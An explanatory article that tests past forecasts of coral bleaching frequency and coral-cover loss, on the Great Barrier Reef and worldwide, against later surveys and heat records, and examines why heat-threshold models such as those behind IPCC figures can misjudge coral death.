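Far more people look for bleaching now than in 1980, and they can report it within hours, so part of the recorded increase might come from more reporting. Hoegh-Guldberg accepted in 1999 that this was probably true to some extent, but argued that it could not explain why mass bleaching was almost absent from the record before 1979. Scientists had worked intensively for years at places such as Heron Island in Australia and the Florida Keys without reporting any. Film-makers who worked on the Great Barrier Reef in the 1960s and 1970s had not seen bleaching on a mass scale, and fishing communities in French Polynesia and Okinawa seemed to have no traditional word for it.

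Existing databases covered some years and regions much better than others, so a simple count of entries would rise as more people contributed. To remove the effect of newly added places, Hughes and colleagues followed the same 100 locations throughout and scored each by the same rules.

If observers missed some severe bleaching in the early 1980s, the record makes the early intervals between events too long and overstates how much they later shortened. But if the true risk had been 17% a year all along, observers in the early 1980s would have had to miss about three in every four severe events, each of which whitened a large share of the corals over tens of kilometres or more. That seems unlikely for so many locations, though a smaller bias is quite possible.

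Satellites measure heat whether or not a diver is there, but they don't observe corals. In 2025 CBS ran a headline that the latest event had turned 84% of reefs "pale white". Science Feedback's *84% of the world’s reefs recently experienced bleaching-level heat stress* corrected it, because 84% was the share of reefs exposed to bleaching-level heat. Some of those reefs did not bleach, and NOAA's *World’s Fourth Mass Coral Bleaching Event Likely Ended in 2025* (2026) describes research into why.

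The two kinds of record can give very different results. By the heat measure, 21% of reefs were affected in 1998 and 68% in 2014 to 2017, a threefold increase. By the count of Hughes and colleagues, 74% of locations bleached in 1997–98 and 75% in 2015–16, almost no change. Both can be right, because a location in their study may stretch for hundreds of kilometres and counts as bleached even if much of its reef area stayed cool. Once three-quarters of locations have bleached, the figure also has little room to rise. The heat measure overstates the growth, because the third event lasted about three years and a longer event reaches more reefs even if no single year is worse. The true growth in extent is probably between the two.

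Surveys of a single reef system have similar problems. Observers in aircraft can score bleaching on hundreds of reefs in a few weeks, but they see only the shallow tops. Corals bleach first and most on their sunlit upper sides, so from above they see the palest part of each colony. Divers can inspect the sides of colonies and the deeper slopes, but they reach far fewer reefs. Survey teams on the Great Barrier Reef therefore dive on a sample of the reefs they have flown over and compare the scores.

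Derek Manzello, who coordinates Coral Reef Watch, said in June 2026 that reefs would now bleach "on a near-annual basis", so the start and end of a global bleaching event were difficult to identify. NOAA plans to rely on field observations of bleaching to decide when global events are happening. "Near-annual" here means that some reefs bleach in most years, whereas Hoegh-Guldberg and others forecast that the same reef will bleach every year.

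### Scoring the forecasts

The table separates forecasts of how often heat returns, how often corals bleach and how severe the events are.

| Forecast | Region | Date | What it forecasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoegh-Guldberg | World | About 2019 | Severity: events like 1998 commonplace | Held for heat on a loose reading, otherwise impossible to check |
| Hoegh-Guldberg | Great Barrier Reef | 2020 | Bleaching every year | Too alarming |
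| Hoegh-Guldberg | Caribbean | 2020 | Bleaching every year | Too alarming |
| Hoegh-Guldberg | South-east Asia | 2020 | Bleaching every year | Too alarming |
| Hoegh-Guldberg | Most oceans | 2050 | Bleaching every year | Not yet due |
| Sheppard | Indian Ocean, 10–15° south | 2010–2025 | Lethal heat every five years | Impossible to check from basin-wide records |
| Donner and colleagues | Most reefs | 2035–2055 | Bleaching every year or two | Not yet due |
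| Van Hooidonk and colleagues, 2016 | Average reef | 2043 or 2054 | Severe heat every year | Not yet due |
| Van Hooidonk and colleagues, 2020 | Average reef | 2034 | Severe heat every year | Not yet due |

The claim that events like 1998 would become commonplace is hard to assess because the paper did not define "commonplace" numerically. In the 20 years after the paper, two global events exposed more reefs to bleaching-level heat than 1998 had. Measured by the number of bleached locations, one event up to 2016 was as widespread as 1998. The forecast holds up as a warning that 1998 would not remain exceptional, but not as a prediction of an event that size every two or three years.

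The forecasts of yearly bleaching by 2020 are much easier to judge, and they were too early. The Great Barrier Reef had mass bleaching in four of the seven summers from 2020 to 2026. The forecast was further off in the Caribbean. Hughes and colleagues found only seven years out of the 37 to 2016 in which more than half of their western Atlantic locations bleached, and most of those locations had escaped a major event since 2010. No other region had more than three such years, so south-east Asia was also far from yearly bleaching four years before its forecast date. Bleaching risk rose slowly in the western Atlantic and fastest in Australasia and the Middle East, whereas Hoegh-Guldberg had expected it to rise fastest in the Caribbean.

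Emissions explain little of the error. Steady growth towards a doubling of the 1975 level would have put carbon dioxide at about 437 parts per million in 2025, close to the actual figure of roughly 425. Aerosols may explain more, because Hoegh-Guldberg found that including their cooling effect delayed the warming of tropical seas by 20 to 40 years in most cases. He called this delay minor, which it is over a century, but it would move an event forecast for 2020 to between 2040 and 2060.

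Sheppard's forecast looks better, though the evidence is indirect. Worldwide, the interval between severe bleaching events at one location had shrunk to about six years by 2016, close to the five he expected for the reefs he thought most at risk. But he forecast the return of heat that had killed most shallow corals, and the severe events recorded by Hughes and colleagues did not necessarily kill that many. Checking the forecast properly would require temperatures and coral surveys from the latitudes he named.

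Bleaching was forecast to stop depending on El Niño between 2029 and 2049, so that forecast is not yet due either, but there are already signs of the change. Of the severe episodes since 1980 that Hughes and colleagues recorded, 42% came outside the four strong El Niños, and the Great Barrier Reef bleached in 2022 during La Niña, the cycle's cool phase. Tropical seas are now warmer during La Niña than they were during El Niño three decades earlier. *Human-Caused Climate Change, Not El Niño, Drives Most Coral Bleaching Events* (Makoye, 2026) reports a study that attributes every global bleaching event of the past four decades to human-caused warming. Yet every strong El Niño since 1998 has coincided with a global event, so El Niño still strongly affects the timing of the largest ones.

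### The dates still ahead

The forecasts of van Hooidonk and colleagues will be the next to fall due. The earliest tests will come from places such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where about a third of the reef cells have dates before 2033. The global average of 2034 can't be confirmed until 2043, and it assumes the highest emissions path, so a miss might reflect lower emissions instead of a fault in the method. Meeting it would also require a rapid change, because severe heat would have to come every year on the average reef from 2034, and nobody reported widespread bleaching on any reef in the southern summer of 2025–26.

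The detailed maps may prove less reliable than the global average. Hughes and colleagues tested whether the places that had warmed most had also bleached most often, and found no significant link in any of their four regions. Bleaching follows short spells of extreme heat, when temperatures rise by much more than the slow long-term warming. Hughes and colleagues concluded that projections of average warming were unlikely to show which reefs would be refuges. Van Hooidonk and colleagues partly address this objection by using the hottest months instead of the yearly average, but their ranking of neighbouring reefs still depends on conditions observed between 1982 and 2008.

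Local weather makes bleaching harder to forecast. Xinhua's *Strong El Nino raises risk of coral bleaching on Great Barrier Reef* (2026) describes research on the doldrums, spells of light wind and clear sky that let the water over the reef heat up. The researchers do not yet know whether existing computer models can predict these spells.

A large test of the shorter-range forecasts is under way. In June 2026 NOAA warned that an expected El Niño could bring back widespread bleaching. *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026) reports that by early December the El Niño was breaking records and the World Meteorological Organization was forecasting marine heatwaves across the Pacific. If the pattern since 1998 holds, a fifth global bleaching event will follow, less than two years after the fourth ended. The shortest gap so far was about four years, between the events of 2010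 and 2014.

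## Forecasts of coral loss against reef surveys

Surveys of living coral show how much coral a reef has lost more reliably than counts of bleaching events, because bleached coral can recover. Several forecasts of coral loss have now reached their target dates. Some predicted the share of the world's reefs that would be "lost", which nobody measures directly. Others predicted coral cover, which surveyors estimate every year on the best-studied reefs.

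### The share of reefs that would be lost

Clive Wilkinson, a marine scientist who coordinated the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN), made the best-known early forecast, which he restated in *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (Wilkinson, 2000). By 1992 the world had lost 10% of its reefs. Another 30% were in a critical state, and Wilkinson forecast that they would be lost within one to two decades "without effective management". A further 30% were threatened with destruction within 20 to 40 years. On this forecast, the critical reefs would be gone by 2012 and the threatened ones by 2032.

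Other accounts worded the forecast differently. In *Coral reefs in decline* (1994), India Environment Portal gave the same two shares of 30%, but only if "current rates of degradation continue", and wrote that the threatened reefs would "suffer severe deterioration". A reef whose coral cover fell from 50% to 15% would fit that description, but few people would call it destroyed.

Wilkinson's later estimate suggests that reefs were lost much more slowly than forecast. For the 2008 edition of the same series, Wilkinson (2008) collected the opinions of 372 reef scientists and managers from 96 countries, who estimated that the world had effectively lost 19% of its reef area. The forecast implied a 40% loss by 2012. At the pace of 1992 to 2008, the loss between 1992 and 2012 would have been about 11 percentage points, roughly a third of the 30 that Wilkinson had forecast.

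Management may have saved some of those reefs, but nobody knows how many. Some of the gap comes from recovery. Experts in the mid-2000s counted a reef as destroyed if it had lost 90% of its corals and was unlikely to recover soon. But they also judged that about two-fifths of the reefs destroyed by the 1998 heat had already recovered.

The 2008 edition cut the forecast loss over the next 10 to 20 years from 30% of reefs to 15%, and the loss over 20 to 40 years from 30% to 20%. It counted both periods from 2008, so these losses are forecast by 2028 and 2048. The new figures were based on business as usual and left out climate change, which is the main cause of coral loss according to later surveys.

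Survey data give a rough independent check. GCRMN's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026) combines 87,299 surveys from 36,886 sites. Average hard coral cover fell from 30.2% of the reef surface between 1980 and 2009 to 27.3% between 2020 and 2024, a relative loss of about 9.5% (95% range 4.0% to 14.5%). If another 30% of reefs had lost 90% of their corals while the rest stayed the same, the relative loss worldwide would have been about 27%.

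GCRMN calls its estimate of coral loss conservative. Surveys were scarce in the early years, and the reference period almost certainly included damaged reefs, so the true loss is probably larger. It would need to be nearly three times the estimate to match the forecast.

In 2000, scientists at a coral reef symposium in Bali gave a similar warning. The Independent reported them as saying that half of the world's reefs could disappear within 25 years unless governments turned large areas of ocean into protected areas. They put the loss by then at about 11%. In 2024, average coral cover was 25.8%, about 15% below the reference period. Half of the world's reefs have not disappeared, though the scientists said only that this could happen.

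The World Resources Institute's *Reefs at Risk Revisited* (2011) forecast the share of reefs that would be "at risk" in 2030 and 2050, and put the share then at 75%. Mark Spalding, a co-author, explained in Global Issues' *Twenty Years to Save Coral Reefs* (2011) that the category included reefs that looked healthy but could soon be spoiled, as well as degraded and lost ones. The share at risk can therefore rise as forecast without any reef losing coral, and a survey of coral cover cannot refute the forecast.

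### The forecast for the Great Barrier Reef in 2022

In 2012, Glenn De'ath and colleagues made the forecast with the clearest number and date. Using AIMS surveys, they estimated that coral cover on the Great Barrier Reef had fallen from 28.0% to 13.8% between 1985 and 2012, "a loss of 50.7% of initial coral cover", as quoted in Science Feedback's *Despite 2021 being a good year for coral health*. They forecast that cover in the central and southern regions would probably fall to 5–10% by 2022 unless the rates of disturbance and coral growth changed significantly.

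Painting (2013), on the climate website Skeptical Science, applied the forecast of 5% to 10% coral cover to the whole reef. De'ath and colleagues' forecast had left out the northern region, where cover stayed fairly stable until the mid-2010s.

A straight line through the whole-reef figures gives a similar answer. Cover had been falling by 0.53 percentage points a year, so ten more years at that pace gives:

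13.8 − (0.53 × 10) = 8.5%

About two-thirds of the loss had come since 1998. Extending that faster pace, about 0.7 points a year, gives 7%.

AIMS's *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2021/2022* (2022) put coral cover at 33% in the central region and 34% in the southern region, more than three times the top of the forecast range. The table gives average hard coral cover in percent. Each year refers to the survey season that ended that year, and the long-term averages run to 2026.

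| Region | Forecast for 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Long-term average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | None | 36 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| Central | 5–10 | 33 | 33.2 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 20.0 |
| Southern | 5–10 | 34 | 38.9 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 29.3 |

A forecast that cover would stay at the whole-reef figure of 13.8% would have been more accurate, with an error of about 20 percentage points in 2022 for the two regions. The middle of De'ath's range, 7.5%, was off by 26 points, which gives a skill score of about −0.3 relative to the no-change forecast.

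The error resembles the one in the forecast of an ice-free Arctic by 2016, because both forecasts extended a trend from close to a record low. Cyclone Hamish in 2009 reduced southern coral cover to its lowest recorded level by 2011, and Cyclone Yasi in 2011 reduced central cover to its lowest by 2012. A forecast starting from those lows needed to allow for regrowth. Central cover had risen to 29% by 2016, and southern cover was 37% by 2017.

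Another AIMS study, published a year before De'ath's, found no net loss of coral. *Disturbance and the Dynamics of Coral Cover on the Great Barrier Reef* (Osborne, Dolman and colleagues, 2011) used fixed sites on 47 reefs and reported that cover averaged 29% from 1995 to 2009, varying between 23% and 33%. Its record began ten years later than De'ath's and ended before Yasi. Fixed sites also tend to show more coral than manta tows, which survey the whole reef, including its sandy back slopes. Osborne's average, used as a forecast for 2022, would have been about five percentage points too low.

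Coral cover in the northern region fell to 13% in 2017, the lowest on record there, after the bleaching of 2016. De'ath and colleagues had left this region out of their forecast, yet it had the steepest fall of the following five years.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The 2012 study and the 2022 report both used AIMS manta tows and cover the same named regions. However, AIMS changed its statistical methods between the two, and in 2022 it surveyed 87 of about 3,000 reefs.

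The averages could still hide reefs that behaved as forecast. The physicist Peter Ridd, a prominent critic of Australian reef science, published AIMS's figures for 11 smaller sectors in a 2022 note, *The Good News On Coral Reefs*. In the eight central and southern sectors, coral cover in 2022 ranged from 15.6% around Innisfail to 58.6% in the Capricorn Bunkers. None of the eight had fallen below 10% in the previous four years, although Innisfail was at 10.2% in 2020.

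The forecast's error was much larger than the effect of how the sectors are weighted. Ridd weighted every sector equally, regardless of how much reef it contains, and estimated coral cover at 29.4% in the central region and 37.4% in the southern region, compared with AIMS's estimates of 33% and 34%.

De'ath and colleagues could defend their forecast by noting that it assumed disturbance would not change. Disturbance did change in one respect, because the Australian government paid divers to kill crown-of-thorns starfish. AIMS thinks culling probably contributed to the low number of starfish in the central region in 2022. *Protecting Great Barrier Reef resilience through effective management of crown-of-thorns starfish outbreaks* found marked coral losses in sectors with little culling. The Swain reefs in the south, for example, lost a median of 46% of their coral in the most recent wave of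 outbreaks.

Starfish were still killing coral in the Swains in 2022, yet the southern region as a whole had 34% coral cover. Other disturbances had grown worse since 2012. About 60% of northern reefs suffered severe heat stress in 2016 and 2017, and coral cover in the central region fell from 29% to 14% between 2016 and 2019. The condition explains at most a small part of the error, so the forecast was too alarming.

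### Two readings of the 2022 high

In August 2022 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of mainstream climate policy, issued a press release headed *Great Barrier Reef Breaks Coral Cover Record Again*. It described the reef as in "excellent health" and said the bleaching events since 2016 had affected overall coral cover very little. Ridd, who wrote the note it announced, complained that the media reported bleaching in "increasingly apocalyptic terms".

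AIMS also reported the record, with 36-year highs across two-thirds of the reef, but warned that fast-growing *Acropora* corals accounted for most of the gain. These branching and plate-shaped corals bleach easily, break in storms and are the starfish's preferred food, so one bad season could reverse the gain.

Ridd was right that an alarming forecast had failed. His complaint about the averages was also fair. AIMS researchers had used a reef-wide figure to report the decline in 2012, but the institute stopped publishing one in 2017, so readers could not compare the recovery directly with the decline. Ridd calculated a reef-wide average of 33.9% for 2022, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. His charge that AIMS had "effectively hidden" the good news is harder to accept, because AIMS reported it in its headline.

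The note also contains a weak argument from probability. Ridd reasoned that each region has about a one-in-three chance of very high cover, so there is only a 1-in-27 chance that all three are high together. This calculation assumes that the regions vary independently, but a heatwave or a run of calm years can affect all of them. Even if they were independent, an event with a 1-in-27 chance each year should happen about once in a 36-year record.

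AIMS surveyed the northern reefs in September and October 2021, so the record northern cover of 36% could not show whether the bleaching of March 2022 had done little harm, as Ridd claimed. Later surveys supported his claim, since northern cover had risen to 39.8% by 2024. The heat of 2022 had been moderate. Only one of the 87 surveyed reefs passed 8 °C-weeks, the threshold for coral death, although aerial observers saw severe bleaching on 18 of the 47 survey reefs they flew over.

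In the summer of 2024, the Great Barrier Reef had its most widespread bleaching on record, two cyclones and flooding. AIMS's *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2024/25* (2025) found that the northern region had lost 24.8% of its coral in a year and the southern region 30.6%, the largest annual falls on record for each. The central region lost 13.9%. One individual reef lost 70.8%. *Acropora* corals were among the hardest hit, and AIMS named bleaching as the main cause of coral death.

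AIMS had warned of this in 2022. It gave no date or probability, but it identified the corals that would die and the kinds of event that would kill them, and the warning came true within three years. Ceccarelli, Wachenfeld and Emslie (2025), in *World’s biggest coral survey confirms sharp decline in Great Barrier Reef*, wrote that the corals that had produced the record had been "one bad summer away" from losing those gains.

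Ridd, in *The Great Barrier Reef Is Doing Fine*, called the fall in coral cover a "small drop" from a record, to a level still twice that of 2012. He is right about the level, but the drop was not small. By his own figures, cover fell from 36% to 29%, a loss of about a fifth of the reef's coral in one year. The plain average of the three regions in 2025 was 28.5%, about the same as De'ath's estimate for 1985, although the two come from different statistical methods. Ridd also argued that if reports of six cataclysmic bleaching events in a decade were true, there should be no coral left. His argument treats bleached corals as dead, but most of the corals that bleached in 2020 and 2022 survived.

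The most recent survey, AIMS's *Annual Summary Report of Coral Reef Condition 2025/26* (2026), found that coral cover on the northern Great Barrier Reef had recovered to 35.1%, close to its 2022 level. Central cover rose to 31.6%, a gain within the margin of error. Southern cover did not recover and, at 26.4%, was below its long-term average. The northern figure may already be out of date, because Cyclone Narelle, a category 5 storm, crossed the region in March 2026 after AIMS had finished most of its surveys there. Two offshore reefs surveyed afterwards had lost up to 5%, although they were about 150 kilometres from the cyclone's track.

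### What coral cover leaves out

Reef scientists often note that high coral cover can hide a change in species. A reef that has swapped slow-growing boulder corals for *Acropora* may have the same cover but be much easier to kill. AIMS says that cover does not measure the diversity or make-up of the corals, and GCRMN says that a reef with stable cover may still be losing fish and other species.

The point is sound, but people apply it unevenly. *Acropora* is the dominant coral group on the Great Barrier Reef, and it drove the earlier falls as well as the recent rise. In Osborne's data, its family accounted for 68% of the change in hard coral between 1995 and 2009. If *Acropora* regrowth is weak evidence about the reef's health, so is much of the decline that De'ath and colleagues extrapolated to 2022.

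Heat kills sturdier corals as well as fragile ones. At permanent sites, the corals lost in 2024 were mainly *Acropora*, but in the southern region, where heat stress exceeded 10 °C-weeks, severe bleaching and death extended into deeper water and affected most groups of coral. If such heat becomes common, the sturdier corals can't be relied on to survive.

Mike Emslie, who leads the AIMS surveys, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that coral cover used to vary with each disturbance but has swung from record lows to record highs over the last 15 years. These swings make any forecast for a single year very uncertain. Coral cover in the central region was at its lowest on record in 2012, then 29% in 2016, 14% in 2019 and 33% in 2022. A forecast of 14% for the region would have matched the 2019 survey but been less than half the cover measured in 2022.

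It is slightly too early to judge the 1999 forecast that most of the Great Barrier Reef would be dead in around 30 years, because about three years remain. For the forecast to come true, coral cover would have to fall from roughly 30% to perhaps half of its usual level or less, and stay there. One more summer like 2024 would not cause that, but several in a row might. The forecast was probably too alarming.

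### The rest of the world

The Great Barrier Reef has fared better than many other reefs, and its record is a poor guide to them. GCRMN divides the world into ten regions and compares their coral in 2020–2024 with that in 1980–2009. The percentages in the table are shares of the coral that was there before.

| Region | Change in hard coral cover |
|---|---|
| The Gulf between Iran and Arabia, with nearby seas | −48.7% |
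| Caribbean | −43.4% |
| Pacific | −18.3% |
| Australia | −10.9% |
| Brazil, East Asian seas, eastern tropical Pacific, Red Sea and Gulf of Aden | No strong evidence of change |
| South Asia | +16.2% |
| Western Indian Ocean | +43.0% |

Hot water killed most of the shallow coral in the western Indian Ocean in 1998. The reference period includes the years after the die-off, so GCRMN describes the rise there as a recovery from an already degraded state. Even so, press reports in 2003 that Indian Ocean reefs could vanish within 20 years were badly wrong.

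Australia's fall seems at odds with the record highs on the Great Barrier Reef. AIMS's *Australia's reefs follow trend of global coral cover decline* (2026) gives the national averages as 30.2% and 26.8%. The national figure includes western reefs, some of which have suffered heavy losses, and GCRMN combines data from many survey programmes, whereas the annual AIMS reports use only manta tows. Those differences probably explain most of the gap, but neither record is good evidence against the other.

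Regional assessments up to the late 1990s suggested that coral loss in the Caribbean might have levelled off, with cover at about 16%. *Disturbance intensification is altering the trait composition of Caribbean reefs* found that cover kept falling by about 0.25 percentage points a year and averaged 9.5% in 2017. A forecast based on the apparent plateau would therefore have underestimated the loss. Since then, a disease that destroys the tissue of stony corals has spread through the region. According to AIMS, corals died in large numbers on almost every Caribbean reef during the latest global bleaching event, and very little coral remains. GCRMN's data stop in 2024, so the figure of −43.4% may understate the loss.

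In the mid-2000s, experts already judged more than half of the reefs in the US Caribbean and the eastern Antilles to be in a critical state, likely to be lost within 10 to 20 years, compared with 3% in Australia and Papua New Guinea. They ranked these regions correctly but were too pessimistic about South-east Asia, where they rated 28% of reefs as critical and surveys show no clear long-term change.

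At the global scale, the losses come in steps, each at the time of a global bleaching event. Cover fell by 6.5% in the first event, 9.9% in the second, 6.6% in the third and 8.9% between 2023 and 2024, with the full effect of the fourth event still to be measured. If reefs had regained nothing in between, the four falls together would have removed about 28% of the world's coral:

1 − (0.935 × 0.901 × 0.934 × 0.911) = 0.28

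Coral cover in 2024 was only about 15% below the reference average. This suggests that regrowth has made up for roughly half of the damage, though the estimate is rough because the baseline is not exactly the pre-1998 level. Early forecasts of loss identified the causes of coral death fairly well, but they usually went wrong by not allowing enough for how fast surviving corals grow back.

Reefs also have less and less time to recover between bleaching events. Coral cover rose by 6% between 2017 and 2019, but the next event reversed the gain. Global coral cover has not returned to its reference level since 2010.

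### Right about the loss, wrong about the cause

De'ath and colleagues attributed 48% of the Great Barrier Reef's coral losses up to 2012 to cyclones, 42% to starfish and only 10% to bleaching. Osborne and colleagues also found that starfish and storms did the most damage. But AIMS says bleaching has become increasingly prominent over the past decade, and it was the main cause of coral death in 2024.

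In 2019, coral cover in the central region was 14% and falling, which might have suggested that De'ath's forecast was on course even though the causes of loss had changed. The forecast extended a trend caused mostly by storms and starfish, but repeated bleaching had since done much of the damage, along with starfish. Culling starfish was a sensible response to the losses up to 2012, but it does not reduce the heat that causes bleaching.

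The global forecasts of the 1990s have a similar weakness. The 1994 account of Wilkinson's figures said that only remote reefs were relatively healthy, as would be expected if fishing, pollution and building caused the damage. But heat reaches remote reefs as easily as those near people. Protected areas, the remedy proposed in Bali, can't keep out warm water, although GCRMN finds that reefs under less local pressure withstand heat better and recover faster. In the Caribbean, heat, disease and storms have all contributed to the decline, and fishing and pollution have added to it in some places, so a forecast based on any one of these causes would have missed much of the loss.

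The verdicts below use the condition and date that each forecaster gave.

| Forecast | Condition | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson: another 30% of reefs lost | Without effective management | 2002–2012 | Too alarming |
| Wilkinson: a further 30% threatened with destruction | As above | 2012–2032 | Not yet due |
| Hoegh-Guldberg: most of the Great Barrier Reef dead | Unless the projected warming stops | About 2029 | Not yet due, probably too alarming |
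| Bali symposium: half of reefs could disappear | Unless large areas are protected | 2025 | Too alarming, though worded as "could" |
| Press, 2003: Indian Ocean reefs in danger of vanishing | None | 2023 | Too alarming |
| Wilkinson, 2008 edition: 15% of reefs seriously threatened with loss | Business as usual, without climate change | 2018–2028 | Not yet due |
| World Resources Institute: share of reefs at risk | Not a forecast of coral loss | 2030 and 2050 | Not yet due |
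| De'ath and colleagues: 5–10% cover, central and southern Great Barrier Reef | Unless disturbance and growth change | 2022 | Too alarming |
| Caribbean loss levelling off | None | From the late 1990s | Too cautious |
| AIMS, 2022: record cover easily reversed | If heat, storms or starfish strike | None | Held |

GCRMN's own simulations suggest that world coral cover will keep falling if major disturbances come more than once in ten years, and since 2010 they have come every four to six years. Unlike most earlier forecasts, this one allows for regrowth. The summary doesn't say how much cover will fall, so the next edition, due in about five years, can show whether cover fell but not whether it fell as much as GCRMN expected.

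## Why heat-threshold models can misjudge coral death

The most influential forecasts of future coral loss come from heat-threshold models. These models project sea temperatures and count a reef as lost, degraded or at risk once heat stress passes a fixed level too often. They do not simulate corals, so their accuracy depends on how closely coral death follows the number of times heat stress passes that level.

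### From heat stress to a lost reef

One of the main forecasts behind the IPCC's reef estimates comes from Frieler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2012), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C is unlikely to save most coral reefs*. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, a German institute that publishes results from the model, describes the method. It starts like the bleaching forecasts of van Hooidonk and colleagues, by adding up modelled heat above each reef cell's usual summer peak, here with CMIP3 temperatures. Three more steps follow:

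1. Count a bleaching event when the total passes 2 °C-months, which is about 8.7 °C-weeks.
2. Assume that a reef needs at least five years to recover, and count the cell as "under risk of severe degradation" if it has more than two events in a decade.
3. Report the share of reef cells at risk for each level of global warming.

Suppose a reef has three heatwaves of 9 °C-weeks in ten years, and each kills a tenth of its coral, which then grows back. The model counts this reef as degraded. It would count a neighbouring reef as safe if that reef had a single heatwave of 25 °C-weeks, even if the heatwave killed nearly all its coral. The method can therefore overstate or understate the damage, and the institute warns that it is not suitable for projecting the future of particular coral species.

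Frieler and colleagues found that keeping more than 10% of reefs out of danger would require limiting warming to below 1.5 °C (1.3 to 1.8 °C, depending on the climate model). A 2012 OA-ICC news summary, *World’s coral reefs at risk from warming waters*, said instead that a limit of 1.5 °C was needed to protect at least half of the reefs.

The projection depends heavily on whether corals adapt. With a fixed threshold, the team projected that about 70% of corals would suffer long-term degradation by 2030, even with ambitious emissions cuts. When the threshold instead rose steadily from 2 to 8 °C-months by 2100, they projected long-term degradation for a third of reefs (range 9% to 60%) under the lowest emissions path and two-thirds (30% to 88%) under a moderate one.

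The assumed adaptation was generous, since six extra °C-months over a three-month summer would let corals tolerate 2 °C more heat by 2100, or roughly 0.2 °C a decade.

It is too early to check the forecast for 2030, but its heat count may turn out to be close. By 2016, a typical location in Hughes and colleagues' record bleached severely 1.7 times per decade, just under the model's limit of two per decade. But many reefs could pass that limit and still have much of their coral alive.

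### The IPCC's 70 to 90%

The best-known projections of coral loss come from the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming. In its chapter on impacts, Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019) projected that 70–90% of today's reef-building corals would be lost at 1.5 °C, and 99% at 2 °C or more. They cited Frieler's study among others.

The 70–90% figure meant different things in different documents. In Frieler's model, it was the share of grid cells at risk. In the IPCC chapter, it was the share of corals lost, while the announcement quoted in ICRI's *Climate Change and Coral Reefs News* said that reefs would "decline" by that much. In a December 2018 article, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues wrote that heat might make 70–90% of today's reef habitat unsuitable.

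The share of reef cells that pass a heat limit can differ greatly from the share of coral that dies. If 80% of cells passed the limit and each lost half of its coral, the world would lose 40% of its coral, not 80%.

Taken literally, the IPCC chapter's figure implies that average global coral cover would fall to between 3% and 8%. In 2024 it was 25.8%, about 15% below the 1980–2009 average, with long-term warming already near 1.35 °C. For the forecast to hold, the 0.15 °C left before 1.5 °C would have to cause several times as much damage as all the warming so far. Damage could accelerate, and reefs may take decades to respond fully, but the chapter's figure doesn't include a date by which the loss should appear.

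The IPCC considered the underlying assumptions conservative. Some of the studies it used assumed that corals could adapt by 0.2 to 1 °C a decade, which nobody had observed, or recover from bleaching in five years, although recovery from mass death usually takes more than 15.

The IPCC also cited Terry Hughes, who led the bleaching study of 100 locations, to support the 99% figure. Yet in Gizmodo's *Why There's Still Hope For The World's Coral Reefs* (2017), Hughes expected many reef species to survive if warming stayed at or below 2 °C. These claims give very different impressions, but both could be right because a species can survive after losing 99% of its colonies.

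### How other methods compare

*Systematic review of the uncertainty of coral reef futures under climate change* (Klein, Roch and Duarte, 2024) covers 79 studies published since 1999 that projected how reefs would respond to warming. Nearly all used one of five methods.

| Method | What it calculates | Share of studies | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-threshold models | How often heat passes a fixed level | 32% | 68% |
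| Population models | Growth, death and competition of corals | 23% | 13% |
| Species distribution models | Where conditions will suit reefs | 23% | Under 7% |
| Ecological-evolutionary models | Population change with adaptation | 12% | Small |
| Meta-analyses | Future effects estimated from experiments | 5% | Under 3% |

Some of the other methods also use thresholds, and 53% of all the studies relied mainly on them. Only 29% projected coral cover, the one common output that divers can measure directly.

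To compare the methods, Klein and colleagues used a standard score for the size of an effect, which is roughly:

score = (future value − baseline value) ÷ spread of the results

Studies that used heat thresholds tended to have the most negative scores. The two that the IPCC drew on, by Frieler and by Schleussner, projected effects at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming as severe as those other methods projected above 4 °C. Their close agreement adds little support for these projections because they used nearly the same assumptions.

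The comparison has three weaknesses. Only eight of the 79 studies published enough data to be included, and Klein and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The score is also higher when a study's results agree with each other, because it is divided by their spread. All of Frieler's results for more than 4 °C put every reef at risk, so there was no spread to divide by and the score was very large. Finally, the analysis compares reef cells at risk with changes in coral cover, which are different measures.

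Better evidence comes from a study that projected coral cover in the Indian Ocean using two methods. The one based on degree heating weeks projected steeper losses than the one that used several measures of past and future stress. This is a single study of one ocean, but it compares the two methods directly.

Scientists who use thresholds had already argued that these models underestimate the harm to corals. When Frieler's paper appeared, its co-author Hoegh-Guldberg said that its assumptions might do so because acidic water could make corals less tolerant of heat (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Most coral reefs are at risk unless climate change is drastically limited* (2012)). University of Leeds researchers who later used a finer grid told The Independent that corals were even more at risk than the 2018 report had suggested. A finer grid improves the temperature estimates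 but doesn't test whether the threshold is right.

### Testing the heat measure on real reefs

Klein and colleagues found that many field tests of heat thresholds show a strong link between degree heating weeks and bleaching, while others show a weak one. Tim McClanahan and colleagues surveyed 226 reefs in several countries and found that degree heating weeks explained only 9% of the variation in bleaching severity. Peak temperature, the length of cool spells and whether temperatures clustered around two separate levels were better predictors.

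That result is strong evidence against using the measure to rank individual reefs. It matters less for predicting whether bleaching will spread as the whole tropics warm, because a measure can miss local differences and still follow the global trend. The survey measured only bleaching, so it did not test whether bleaching led to death.

In 2016, heat caused a mass die-off on the northern Great Barrier Reef, where two-thirds of the corals died within six months, according to Eco-Business' *The world’s coral reefs are in trouble*. A separate study by Hughes and colleagues found that corals there began to die where heat stress passed 3 to 4 °C-weeks, less than half of Frieler's threshold, so the model's threshold was too high for those reefs.

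Its assumption about recovery proved more accurate there than the IPCC expected. Northern coral cover rose from a record low to a record high in the five years to 2022, though most of the growth was in vulnerable *Acropora* corals. In Palau, in the western Pacific, coral cover recovered less than a decade after the 1998 heat, according to *Climate-change refugia in the sheltered bays of Palau*.

### Whether corals are becoming more tolerant

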